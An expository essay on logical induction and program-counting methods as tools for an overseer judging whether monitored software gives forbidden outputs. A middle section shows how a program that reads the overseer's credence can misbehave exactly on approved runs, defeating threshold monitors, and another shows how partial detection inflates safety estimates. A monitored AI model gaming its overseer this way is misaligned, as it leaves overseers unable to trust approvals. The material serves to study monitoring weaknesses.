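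A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in n. The program has to write the strategy's formulas but doesn't have to calculate the prices that go into them, which may take far longer.

Traders don't need to know anything about the subject of the sentences they trade. One example trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in amounts proportional to the price difference. If φ costs 50p and "not not φ" costs 60p, it buys a tenth of a share of the first and sells a tenth of a share of the second, and is 1p better off in every plausible world. Many prediction algorithms pool experts' forecasts, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their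 traders don't have to make forecasts, so each can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's net worth on day n in a world W is

the sum, over days i ≤ n and sentences φ, of T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where T_i(φ) is the number of shares of φ it bought on day i, P_i(φ) is the price it paid, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. Now calculate this for every day and for every world that was plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the resulting set of numbers has a lower bound but no upper bound.

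A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor over that process.

Suppose the price of R(n) on day n is always 70p, and the proof of R(n) arrives on day n². A trader buys one share, waits for the proof, and then buys a share of a later R(n).

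| Day | Event | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Buys R(10) for 70p | −70p | 30p |
| 100 | Proof of R(10) arrives; buys R(100) for 70p | −40p | 60p |
| 10,000 | Proof of R(100) arrives; buys R(10,000) for 70p | −10p | 90p |
| 100,000,000 | Proof of R(10,000) arrives; buys another share for 70p | 20p | 120p |

Each proof adds 30p to the trader's net worth. Its net worth never falls below −70p in any plausible world and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the market. To detect proofs, the trader can use part of each day's computing time to rerun the deductive process. It may detect a proof late, but this only delays its next purchase.

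A logical inductor therefore can't price R(n) at 70p on day n for infinitely many n. The same is true of 99p, because the trader would still make 1p each time. The price of R(n) on day n must approach £1, although the proof won't arrive until day n². The argument would also work if the proof arrived on day 2^n, because the trader can wait.

This strategy would lose money if the program often left its range. If this happened on one in three of the inputs the trader bought shares on, the trader would make 30p twice for every 70p it lost, and its losses would grow without limit. A trader that sold the shares would then profit, which is how the criterion also leads to calibrated prices.

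The criterion sets no limit on how much the market may lose before it improves. A market that kept the price at 70p for a million purchases would lose £300,000 to this trader and could still be a logical inductor, provided it corrected the price afterwards.

The lower bound in the definition excludes traders that profit only by risking ever larger losses. A trader might buy ten shares at a low price and sell them at a high one, then do the same with a hundred shares, then with a thousand. It profits on every batch, but the amount it could lose grows without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market. To prove that prices in a logical inductor settle down, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that never holds more than one share. If a price kept swinging between 40p and 60p, this trader would make 20p on each swing and never risk more than 40p.

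### Profit without a proof

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the overseer has a second program, a controller that runs forever. Let V be the sentence "the controller eventually opens the valve", and suppose that the axioms of arithmetic don't settle it. The market prices V and "not V" at 40p each, as in an example from an early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues. A trader buys one share of each every day, spending 80p on the pair. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth £1 in all of them. If the prices don't change, the trader is £20 ahead after a hundred days.

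A trader can exploit inconsistent prices on different sentences in the same way. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. In the final paper's example, a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. At first, the trader could lose the whole $5, because both sentences are false in some plausible world. Once the deductive process produces "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world.

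Buying V alone at 40p every day would not exploit the market, because the trader's possible losses would keep growing along with its possible gains. After a hundred days, it would be £60 ahead in some plausible worlds and £40 behind in others. But if the price of V fell towards zero, another trader could buy one share at 50p or less, a second at 25p or less, a third at 12.5p or less, and so on. It would never spend more than £1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth £1 in the worlds where V is true. Some of those worlds would always remain plausible, because the deductive process never refutes V. This trader would therefore exploit the market, so a logical inductor can't let the price of V go to zero.

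In the last example, V is false, because if the controller ever opened the valve, a record of the run up to that point would prove V. The trader's shares are therefore worthless, and it counts as an exploiter only because arithmetic can't rule out worlds where V is true. "Making money" in the definition depends on which worlds the axioms leave open, even if V is false. This makes no difference to R(n), which a finite run settles, but it matters to anyone who reads the price of V as the chance that the valve will open.

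### Finding prices that a trader can't beat

The early draft explains the basic idea of how an algorithm can satisfy the criterion, using a finite number of traders. Each trader starts with one dollar, and the algorithm blocks any trade it can't afford. The algorithm then adds up all the orders and finds prices at which they cancel out, so that for every share one trader buys, another sells one. Money then only moves between traders, and since they started with a fixed amount, none of them can become infinitely rich.

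The full algorithm has to cope with infinitely many traders, and the final paper builds it from three parts: MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker takes in one trading strategy for day n and all the earlier prices. It puts out a price list for day n at which that strategy gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world. (The amounts from here on are in pounds, which changes nothing.)

To see that such prices exist, start with any prices for the sentences in the strategy and adjust each of them by the rule

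new price = max(0, min(1, old price + number of shares the strategy buys)).

Adding shares to a price raises the price when the strategy is buying and lowers it when the strategy is selling, though the sum has no economic meaning. If the strategy mentions k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

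At a fixed point, the strategy either trades no shares of a given sentence, buys them at £1, or sells them at zero. Nobody can profit from buying a share for £1 or giving one away, so the strategy gains nothing in any world. For the strategy that buys R(n) below 80p, with the smooth cut-off between 75p and 80p, every price from 80p to £1 is a fixed point. For a strategy that buys R(n) at any price, the only fixed point is £1.

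Without continuity, there might be no fixed point. For example, a strategy might buy one share at any price below 50p and sell one share at 50p or above. The rule then moves every price below 50p to £1 and every other price to zero, so no price stays the same. Whatever price MarketMaker chose, the strategy would gain at least 50p in some world. That could be the real world if the sentence were "the price of this sentence today is below 50p". If the strategy instead moves smoothly from buying at 49p to selling at 51p, there must be a price in between at which it doesn't trade, and MarketMaker can choose that price.

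Fixed points can be irrational numbers, so MarketMaker uses an approximation. It goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the strategy gains at most 2^−n in every world. Continuity ensures that the search ends, because any prices close enough to the fixed point keep the gain within this limit. Only the sentences in the strategy matter, so each list needs checking against only finitely many truth assignments. The permitted gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to no more than £1, so a single trader whose strategies go through MarketMaker every day can never gain more than £1 in total.

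### Capping losses and combining traders

MarketMaker can defeat one trader, but the criterion requires the market to resist every efficient trader at once. The algorithm therefore combines them into a single trader. It must first limit each trader's losses, because one trader's large losses could otherwise offset another's profits.

Budgeter takes a budget of b pounds, a trader's strategies up to day n and the earlier prices, and returns a version of the day n strategy that the trader can afford. If the trader's past trades have already left it b pounds or more behind in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter replaces the strategy with no trade. Otherwise, it compares what the trader might lose today with what it has left in each plausible world, and shrinks the whole trade enough to stay within the budget in all of them. Suppose the budget is £1, and in some world the trader's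 past trades have lost 40p and today's trade would lose another 90p. The trader has only 60p left in that world, so Budgeter cuts the trade to two-thirds of its size.

A trader's winnings add to its remaining budget, so a trader that has done well can risk more. A budget of b pounds has no effect on a trader whose losses would never have reached b pounds. By definition, every trader that exploits the market has some limit to its losses, so for each one, some budget is large enough to leave its trades unchanged.

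TradingFirm takes the day number n and the earlier prices, and outputs one combined strategy. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no algorithm can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time. So it pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. If the program has not output a valid strategy for day n within that limit, the pair makes no trade that day. The resulting list includes every efficient trader.

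On day n, TradingFirm uses the first n traders on the list. It includes trader k with every possible budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the trades of each copy by 2^(−k−b). This looks like an infinite sum, but above a certain budget the caps have no effect on that day's trades, so the remaining copies are identical and TradingFirm can add them up in one step. A copy with budget b can't lose more than b pounds, so the most the whole firm can lose is

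the sum, over all k and b, of b × 2^(−k−b) = £2.

If any trader on the list exploits the market, one of its copies has unlimited gains. Scaling down that copy's trades by a fixed factor, however large, leaves its gains unlimited, and the other copies can't lose more than £2 between them. So the whole firm exploits the market as well.

### The daily cycle

Each day, TradingFirm computes a combined trading strategy from the earlier prices and the facts established so far. MarketMaker then finds prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. These prices are the day's credences, and TradingFirm uses them along with the earlier prices the next day.

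These prices form a logical inductor because no efficient trader can exploit them. If one could, the firm would exploit them too, but MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm never gains more than £1.

The same reasoning limits what each trader can win. Suppose the trader that buys R(n) shares one at a time is fifth on the list. It never risks more than 70p, so a budget of £1 is enough, and the firm scales down the trades of its copy with that budget by 2^6, or 64. The firm gains at most £1 and the other copies lose at most £2 in total, so the copy's scaled-down gains can't exceed £3. The trader therefore can't gain more than £192, which is 640 profits of 30p. If it were hundredth on the list, the limit would be about 8 × 10^30 pounds.

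A case with two traders shows how prices change as evidence comes in. Suppose the second trader on the list buys 0.9 − p shares of R(n) when the price is p, so it buys below 90p and sells above. The third buys 0.2 − p shares, and no other trader is interested in R(n). Their total weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so their orders cancel out when

(0.9 − p)/4 + (0.2 − p)/8 = 0,

which gives a price of about 67p. This is the average of 90p and 20p with twice as much weight on the first. As proofs of R(1), R(2) and so on arrive, the third trader loses money on every share it has sold. Its copies use up their budgets, those with small budgets first, and the price moves towards 90p. A trader further down the list that was willing to pay 99p would then begin to profit and push the price higher still.

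Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's input as a stream of facts about numbered sentences, for instance that at least one of sentences 92,305 and 19,666 is true. The input doesn't have to include what the sentences mean. The algorithm derives everything else in its credences by trying out betting programs on this stream.

### Why traders have a time limit

If traders could use unlimited computation, no computable market could satisfy the criterion. For each n, there is a sentence S(n) equivalent to "the price of S(n) on day n is below 50p". An unlimited trader could run the market's algorithm to find that price. If it was below 50p, the sentence would be true and the trader would buy a share; otherwise the sentence would be false and the trader would sell one. Either way, the trader would gain at least 50p. Requiring trades to vary continuously with prices would not prevent this,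 because the trader would order a fixed number of shares instead of using a formula that depends on the price.

A logical inductor must therefore take longer to compute its prices than the traders it resists take to compute their trades, or one of them could use this trick. The running time of the algorithm described above grows faster than any polynomial.

The choice of polynomial time is mostly a matter of convenience. Two polynomial-time procedures run one after the other still take polynomial time, so it is easy to build the traders in the proofs out of smaller parts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the definition doesn't depend on this choice. One could instead limit traders to some multiple of n² steps on day n, or to some multiple of n, and the three parts of the algorithm would work in the same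 way.

A stricter limit on traders' running time lets the market's prices be computed faster, but those prices then have to reflect fewer patterns. Suppose the program does leave its range on some inputs, and a check of the source code that takes n³ steps can identify those inputs. A market that resists all polynomial-time traders must eventually price R(n) at least as well as this check would. If the market resists only traders limited to n² steps, its prices may never become that accurate, and a slower trader could make money from it forever. An overseer that chose such a limit would in effect be choosing which tests of a program its credences have to take into account.

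### The comparison with Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner considers fair one at a time but that together lose it money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used such bets to argue for the rules of probability, since a reasoner is open to a Dutch book exactly when it breaks those rules. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out, in 1990, that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard. A bookmaker can make one by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe.

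The logical induction criterion weakens the classical requirement. Yuan describes it as requiring that no efficient bookmaker can win arbitrarily large amounts without taking on arbitrarily large risks. The overseer's credences in the counter and valve claims, for example, let an opponent who had traced the code win 30p. On the classical view, the overseer is incoherent from the start, while under Hacking's weakened rules, it is incoherent only once it notices that the first claim implies the second. The logical induction criterion allows these credences temporarily. Once the deductive process has produced the implication, a trader can take 30p every day until the prices change, so they have to change eventually.

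The criterion is stricter than the classical argument in one respect, though. A Dutch book has to make its victim lose in every possible case, while an exploiter only has to be able to win without limit in some plausible worlds, as long as its losses are limited in all of them. This is why the trader that bought ever cheaper shares of V counted as an exploiter. The classical argument doesn't rule out a price of zero for V, because that price wouldn't expose the reasoner to a sure loss.

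Whether losing bets shows anything about rationality is debatable. Nobody thinks a gambler irrational for losing to someone with inside information about a horse race, so the classical argument counts only losses that are certain before the race begins. This distinction is harder to make with logical facts, since a bookmaker who has traced the code could be seen as exposing a contradiction or as using inside information. The criterion doesn't need the distinction because it treats mistakes about logic like mistakes about horses. A reasoner may lose some money through either kind of mistake, but shouldn't keep making it once an efficient strategy could correct it.

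Garrabrant and colleagues also defend the criterion by pointing to its results. They collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and designed their algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers. Ten others followed, including calibration and consistency in the limit. This is good evidence that the criterion is fruitful, but it doesn't show that every sensible reasoner must satisfy it. An overseer doesn't have to trade with anyone, so it can avoid losing money by not betting. The better reason for it to care about the criterion is that a trader with endless profits is also a short, fast procedure for improving the overseer's credences, which the overseer has failed to use.

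## What logical induction tells an overseer with a finite budget

To prove that logical inductors have some property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market without it.

Most of the results concern an endless list of claims, one for each day. In these results, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches some correct value as n grows. In the examples below, R(n) is again the claim that the extended version of the 40-bit program stays in range on input n.

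### Patterns that no single proof covers

The simplest result covers a list of claims whose nth entry a program can write out in polynomial time. If the deductive process eventually proves every claim on the list, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches £1, however long the proofs take. If it eventually refutes every claim instead, the price approaches zero. The claims R(n) meet both conditions for the £1 case if the program they describe always stays in range, which is why their price had to rise long before the proofs arrived.

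Checking the nth claim on day n is an arbitrary choice. The list R(1), R(4), R(9) and so on is just as easy to write out, so the price of R(n²) on day n also approaches £1. For large n, the price of R(n) also stays close to £1 on every day after day n.

A logical inductor also learns relations between claims that it can't yet settle. Suppose the program controls seven warning lights and always turns on exactly three, but a long calculation determines which three. By day n, the prices of the seven claims about input n will add up to about £3, even if the market can't yet predict which lights will be on. If an error flag always means that the valve stays shut, the price of "the valve stays shut on input n" will end up at least as high as the price of "the flag is up on input n", apart from an error that shrinks towards zero. An overseer with such credences would eventually stop making mistakes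 like the one about the counter and the valve, even on inputs for which it hadn't yet traced the code.

Turing's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides halting for every program, but a logical inductor can still learn to predict halting on many lists of programs. If every program on a list that can be generated quickly halts, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n approaches £1. Only the source code has to be quick to generate, and the programs may run for any length of time. If arithmetic instead proves that no program on the list halts, the price approaches zero.

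Some programs run forever although arithmetic can't prove it. For such a program, the price of "this program halts" can't fall to zero, for the same reason that the price of V, the claim that the controller eventually opens the valve, couldn't. But the price of "this program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for any computable function f.

An overseer can apply this to the controller by writing a second program that runs the controller and halts when the valve opens. If the controller never opens the valve, the price of "the valve opens within 10^n steps" on day n approaches zero. The result about provable patterns covers these claims because a finite run would refute each one. Someone who wants to know whether the valve will open should ask whether it will open by a deadline, because the price of V partly reflects what arithmetic can't prove.

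A similar gap separates single inputs from all inputs. Let U be the claim that the program stays in range on every input, and suppose that arithmetic can't prove it. The price of U then stays below £1 forever, even though the price of each R(n) reaches £1 in the limit. The two prices are still related, because arithmetic proves that U implies R(5), and the market comes to price U no higher than R(5). Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, therefore go too far when they object that logical induction reveals nothing about how a claim about a single number relates to the claim that some number satisfies it. But the market doesn't meet Gaifman's condition, which would tie the price of U to the prices of claims about longer and longer lists of inputs. No algorithm can meet that condition in full.

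### Programs that fail some of the time

Suppose the program leaves its range on a tenth of its inputs, and no fast method can predict which ones. More precisely, if a polynomial-time rule picks out infinitely many inputs, 90% of those inputs stay in range in the long run, even if the rule uses the market's prices. Under these conditions, the price of R(n) on day n approaches 90p.

The rate can also vary in a predictable way. If the program stays in range on 99% of even-numbered inputs and 81% of odd-numbered ones, the overall rate is still 90%, but the price will approach 99p on even days and 81p on odd days.

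Logical inductors are calibrated in the following sense. Take the days on which the price of R(n) is between 75p and 85p, and suppose there are infinitely many of them. If the fraction of those claims that are true settles down to a limit, that limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. (The exact statement gives less weight to days on which the price is very close to either end.)

The fraction may never settle, though. In a version of an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the inputs come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single bit that is very hard to compute determines whether the program stays in range on a whole block. A reasoner that can't compute the bits should have a credence of 0.5 in each R(n), and the price does approach 50p. But the fourth block contains 1,000 of the first 1,111 inputs, so when it ends, either at least 90% of the claims so far are true or at least 90%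 are false. The next block may reverse this, and the fraction can keep swinging forever. A calibration check would usually make these credences look badly calibrated, although they are the best available. An overseer could face this problem if many of its programs share a library, because one bug would make them all fail together.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80% claims come true too rarely can hide this by also assigning 80% to some claims it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, that no fast rule for picking days reveals a lasting bias. If each true claim counts as 1 and each false claim as 0, the average of price minus truth value over the picked days converges to zero, if it converges at all.

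Logical Induction guarantees convergence if a fast computation can determine whether each picked claim was true before the next picked day arrives. If running the program on input n takes about n steps, the rule can pick every day. If it takes 2^n steps, the rule could pick days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Day 65,536 is 179 years away, and the next day the rule could pick has a number 19,729 digits long.

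### Trusting a later credence

For a logical inductor, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches the price that the market currently expects for it on a later day, such as day 2n or day 2^n. If the market assigns equal probability to later prices of 99p and 61p, today's price should be about 80p. Likewise, an overseer that plans to keep calculating and expects its credence to rise on average should raise that credence now.

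By a related theorem, even if today's price of R(n) is 20p, the market's credence in R(n) conditional on the later price being above 95p is at least about 0.95. So an overseer with such credences could adopt the rule "run the program if tomorrow's credence in R(n) is above 0.95" and expect at least 95% of the runs it allows to go well. This doesn't prove that they will, since the expectation comes from the same reasoner whose credences are in question.

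The theorem needs a soft cut-off at 95p, where a price slightly above 95p counts only partly. Some claims are about the later price itself, and these make the theorem false if the cut-off is sharp.

### A program that reads the overseer's credence

Suppose that on day n, the monitored program receives the overseer's credence in M(n), the claim that the program will give a forbidden output that day. The program gives the forbidden output exactly when this credence is below one half. A credence of 0.2 therefore makes M(n) true and a credence of 0.8 makes it false, so an overseer that was certain either way would be wrong.

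Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of M(n) on day n approaches 50p, the cut-off used by the program. Traders that have noticed the pattern buy when the price is clearly below 50p and sell when it is clearly above. Because their trades vary smoothly with the price, their orders balance at a price close to 50p. If the program used a different cut-off, the price would approach that instead.

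Suppose the only active trader buys 100 × (0.5 − x) shares when the price is x pounds. It buys one share at 49p, sells one at 51p and doesn't trade at 50p. MarketMaker can set a price slightly off 50p, but on day 20 it has to keep the trader's possible gain below 2^−20 pounds, or about a ten-thousandth of a penny, so the price must be within about 0.000002p of 50p.

Whether the program misbehaves depends on which side of 50p the price falls. The fraction of days on which it misbehaves repeatedly comes close to one half, and no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by predicting the side. The overseer therefore can't do better than a credence of about 0.5.

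An overseer that applies a sharp threshold to that credence still gets every decision wrong. Suppose it approves the program when its credence in M(n) is below 0.5 and blocks it otherwise. The program misbehaves on exactly the days when the overseer approves it. If the overseer approves it on 50 days out of 100, all 50 approved runs give the forbidden output, and the 50 blocked runs would have been harmless. Deciding by coin toss would be right about half the time.

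If the overseer uses a stricter threshold and approves only when its credence in M(n) is below 0.01, it will block this particular program nearly every day. But a programmer who knows the new threshold can write a program that misbehaves exactly when the credence is below 0.01. The credence then approaches 0.01 and falls just below it on roughly one day in a hundred. The overseer allows far fewer bad runs than before, but the program still misbehaves on every run it allows.

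The overseer could also approve at random, with a probability that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as its credence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the program can't see the random draw, about half the approved runs of the original program will go wrong instead of all of them, which is still far too many. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a similar problem for an agent that chooses actions, in which one option would yield a reward only if the agent chose the other.

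A better defence is to keep the credence from the program. The overseer has the source code, so it may be able to see that the program requests this number, and it can refuse to supply it. The program would need about as much computing power as the overseer used to calculate the credence itself, unless it found a shortcut, and the overseer can cap its running time.

### No guarantee for any particular day

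All these theorems describe what happens eventually. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a market learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price of the nth claim on day n stays within that margin. The theorems put no limit on how late that day may be.

The criterion doesn't constrain any single credence. If you change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every credence on day 23 to zero. The criterion still holds, roughly because a trader can gain or lose only a limited amount in a limited number of days, so the changed days can't determine whether its profits are limited or unlimited.

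Suppose an overseer assigns 0.999 credence to every safety claim for a hundred years without looking at any code, then switches to a logical inductor's prices. Its credences still satisfy the logical induction criterion. If it priced one claim a day about the original 40-bit program, it could get all 1.1 trillion of them wrong and still satisfy the criterion, provided it went on to other questions afterwards. So the fact that a credence came from a logical inductor doesn't justify approving a program today.

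The algorithm is more constrained than the criterion because it limits what each trader can win. But it adds only one new trader a day. If the list of traders starts with the shortest programs, a trader whose program is 100 bits long, or about 13 characters of text, might not enter until around day 10^30. The universe is about 5 × 10^12 days old. An overseer could list the traders it considers most useful first, but it would then be relying on its own judgement about which patterns matter.

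The daily calculation is also enormous. For forty unrelated sentences, Budgeter may have to check 2^40 combinations of truth values to find a trader's worst loss. MarketMaker's search is longer still, because even if it considered only prices in whole pennies, there would be about 10^80 possible price lists for those sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a definite running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and rational numbers. They expect a trade-off between the computing time for each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leave it to others to work out.

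"Logical Induction" proves that no algorithm can take any sentence and any margin of error and name a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of £1 if the sentence is provable. If such an algorithm existed, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the one named for that margin, on which the price is further from £1 than the margin allows. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price has a limit below £1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic. This leaves open whether useful bounds exist for narrower classes, such as claims about programs with a time limit.

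An overseer also needs to concentrate its effort on the program it is checking, which the algorithm cannot do. There is no way to make it spend the next hour on question A, whether the 40-bit program ever gives the forbidden output. It assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders mention. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

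Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that any theory could do much better than logical induction. They write that a theory of how best to spend ten hours on a particular computer on any given problem "cannot exist". Their own theory therefore also describes what an agent learns in the limit. An agent that satisfies it must eventually treat distant binary digits of pi as even bets, but it doesn't have to start that way. Their remark is about a theory for all problems, though, and an overseer may need one only for a limited class of programs. The forum post *More Narrow Models of Credences* calls for something closer to that, a way to specify credences that vary with the amount of computation behind them.

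### Harms that nobody detects

The guarantee of unbiasedness depends on the overseer finding out which claims were true. For R(n), the overseer only has to run the program. But nobody may ever find out whether an AI system's advice subtly misled someone, or whether code it wrote contains a hidden weakness.

Suppose the overseer prices "this action is harmless" at 90p for every action a system takes, but half the actions do harm that nobody detects. A trader that knows this could sell one share for each action. Like the trader that bought V every day, it wouldn't exploit the market, because the deductive process never settles the claims and so the trader's possible losses grow without limit.

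A cleverer trader could not solve this problem, because the criterion depends only on the prices and the facts the deductive process produces. If those stay the same, the prices satisfy the criterion whether half the actions are harmful or none are.

Partial detection can be worse than none if the overseer treats the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful, a monitor catches a fifth of those, and the log records every other action as harmless. If the caught cases follow no predictable pattern, a logical inductor trained on the log as fact will come to assign a 98% probability to "this action is harmless". That is perfectly calibrated against the log, but the correct figure is 90%.

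Ordinary prediction markets have a related difficulty with questions that have no fixed date for an answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a market on such a question often ends up predicting whether someone will prove a claim rather than whether it is true. They propose turning each claim into a game. Someone who holds a share in U, the claim that the program stays in range on every input, must let an opponent name a finite list of inputs. The share then covers only the claim that the program stays in range on those inputs, which a finite calculation can settle. The price of U therefore depends partly on how good the opponents are at finding inputs that take the program out of range.

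Logical induction could help an overseer assess claims that cover too many cases to check. It doesn't help with undetected harm, because the construction assumes that the truth of every basic claim eventually becomes known.

### Approximations and guarantees at finite times

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that their theory is useful as a standard for practical methods to approximate. They compare it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which combines the forecasts of all computable predictors and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method in full, but statisticians get good results by combining a modest number of forecasters and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that combining a modest number of traders will work as well for logical claims.

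Any finite record of credences could have come from a logical inductor, so it is hard to tell how closely a practical method approximates one. But an overseer could write fifty simple trading strategies, run them against its past credences, and measure how much each would have won. Suppose one strategy sells R(n) whenever input n sends the program into a certain old module. If that strategy keeps winning, the overseer has been too confident about that module. This check uses only finite records and takes little computation, but it can find only the mistakes that somebody thought to write a strategy for.

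Using weaker traders also reduces the computation needed to find prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016 that someone could pick a narrow subject, collect traders that run in constant or linear time, and find approximately stable prices by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. They called it an open question whether this would work well. In small teaching versions of the algorithm, the user supplies a few traders by hand because going through all programs would take far too long. Nobody appears to have published a monitoring system built on logical induction.

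Online learning theory, which studies forecasters that learn from one outcome after another, offers guarantees that hold at finite times. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) uses logarithmic loss to compare a combined predictor with every predictor in its pool, on every finite sequence of outcomes. A forecaster that gave probability q to the actual outcome loses log2(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024.

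Suppose an overseer has a thousand cheap monitors that each predict whether the program will stay in range on the next input. It starts by giving them equal weight and shifts weight towards the ones that predict well, using Bayes' rule. The probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the probabilities that the thousand monitors give to it. It is therefore at least a thousandth of the probability that the best monitor gives, so

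loss of the combined forecast ≤ loss of the best monitor + log2(1,000),

and log2(1,000) is just under 10 bits. This holds after ten inputs or after a million, without any assumption about how the outcomes arise. Over a million inputs, the extra loss is at most about 0.00001 bits per prediction. Nothing in the logical induction criterion gives an overseer a number like this.

However, the guarantee depends on how good the monitors in the pool are, and the overseer has to learn the outcome after each prediction. It is also weakest for a first failure after a long safe run, which is where an overseer most needs it. Suppose the program stays in range on the first million inputs and fails on the next one. One of the thousand monitors predicts this perfectly, while the other 999 are always certain that the program will stay in range. All the monitors make the same correct predictions for the first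 million inputs, so their weights stay equal, and the combined forecast gives the failure a probability of only 1 in 1,000. All the weight moves to the monitor that was right only after the forbidden output has happened.

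## Counting and sampling a program's runs

An overseer would rather learn about a forbidden output before the program is put into use. It can work out from the code which inputs lead to such an output and count them, or it can run the program on random inputs and check the outputs. Both methods can bound the failure rate (question B) after a finite amount of work.

### Counting inputs path by path

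Suppose the 40-bit program reads its input as two 20-bit numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1,048,575, and then does the following:

```
d = a - b
if d > 1048570:  open the valve
else:            keep the valve shut
```

Symbolic execution runs code on symbols instead of numbers. After the first line, d stands for the expression a − b. At the second line, a and b can still have any values, so the analysis follows both branches and records for each one the condition an input must meet to take it, called the path condition. The path condition is a − b > 1,048,570 for the path that opens the valve and a − b ≤ 1,048,570 for the other.

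In 2012, Jaco Geldenhuys, Matthew Dwyer and Willem Visser added a counting step and called the result probabilistic symbolic execution. The analysis counts the inputs that satisfy each path condition and divides each count by the number of possible inputs. In the example, a − b equals 1,048,575 for one pair of numbers, 1,048,574 for two pairs, and so on down to 1,048,571 for five pairs. So 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 inputs open the valve, and the failure rate is 15/2^40, or about 1.4 × 10^-11. This answers questions A and B without running the program. A million random runs would have about a 1 in 73,000 chance of finding any of the 15 inputs.

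Several paths can lead to the same output. In a flight-control example from *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020), the code calls a supervisor if the altitude is above 9,000, or if it is lower but an obstacle lies within a certain circle. Each input follows only one path, so the probability of a call is the sum of the two path probabilities. Similarly, *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) defines a program's reliability as the number of inputs on all its correct paths divided by the total number of inputs.

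### What the counting costs

Exact counting gets much slower as conditions involve more variables. Böhme (2019), in *MCPA*, cites experiments in which a counter took less than 3 minutes for a simple condition on four variables and almost 24 hours for a similar one on eight.

Approximate counters give up some accuracy for speed. One method draws a box around the solutions, samples points in the box, and multiplies the fraction that satisfy the condition by the number of points in the box. For the valve program, a must be at least 1,048,571 and b at most 4, which gives a box of 5 × 5 = 25 points. About 60% of the sampled points would satisfy the condition, giving an estimate of about 15 solutions. Böhme objects that such tools report an estimate without a margin of error.

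Counters based on random parity conditions come with a guarantee on their accuracy. They add conditions such as "an even number of bits 3, 8 and 21 are 1s", each of which removes about half the solutions, until few enough are left to list. If 50 solutions remain after 20 such conditions, there were originally about 50 × 2^20, or 52 million.

The number of paths is often a bigger problem than the counting. Each "if" can double the number of paths, so a program that tests its forty input bits one after another may have 2^40 paths with one input each. Analyzing the paths is then no better than trying every input. A loop can have infinitely many paths, one for each number of iterations, so the tool described in *Symbolic Semantics for Probabilistic Programs* (Voogd, Johnsen and colleagues, 2023) follows loops only up to a fixed limit.

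An incomplete analysis can still give a useful range for the failure rate. Suppose half the remaining inputs exit a loop in each round, and every path of up to 20 rounds is safe. Only about one input in a million goes further, so the failure rate is between zero and about one in a million. Question A remains open because the analysis hasn't covered those inputs.

Neural networks have a great many paths. In a common design, each artificial neuron outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on, which works like an "if" statement. A network of 300 such neurons could have up to 2^300 paths, though many are impossible. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid listing paths by splitting the input space into regions. They prove some regions safe and others unsafe, which gives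 a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour, and then split the most probable unresolved regions further.

### Running the program instead

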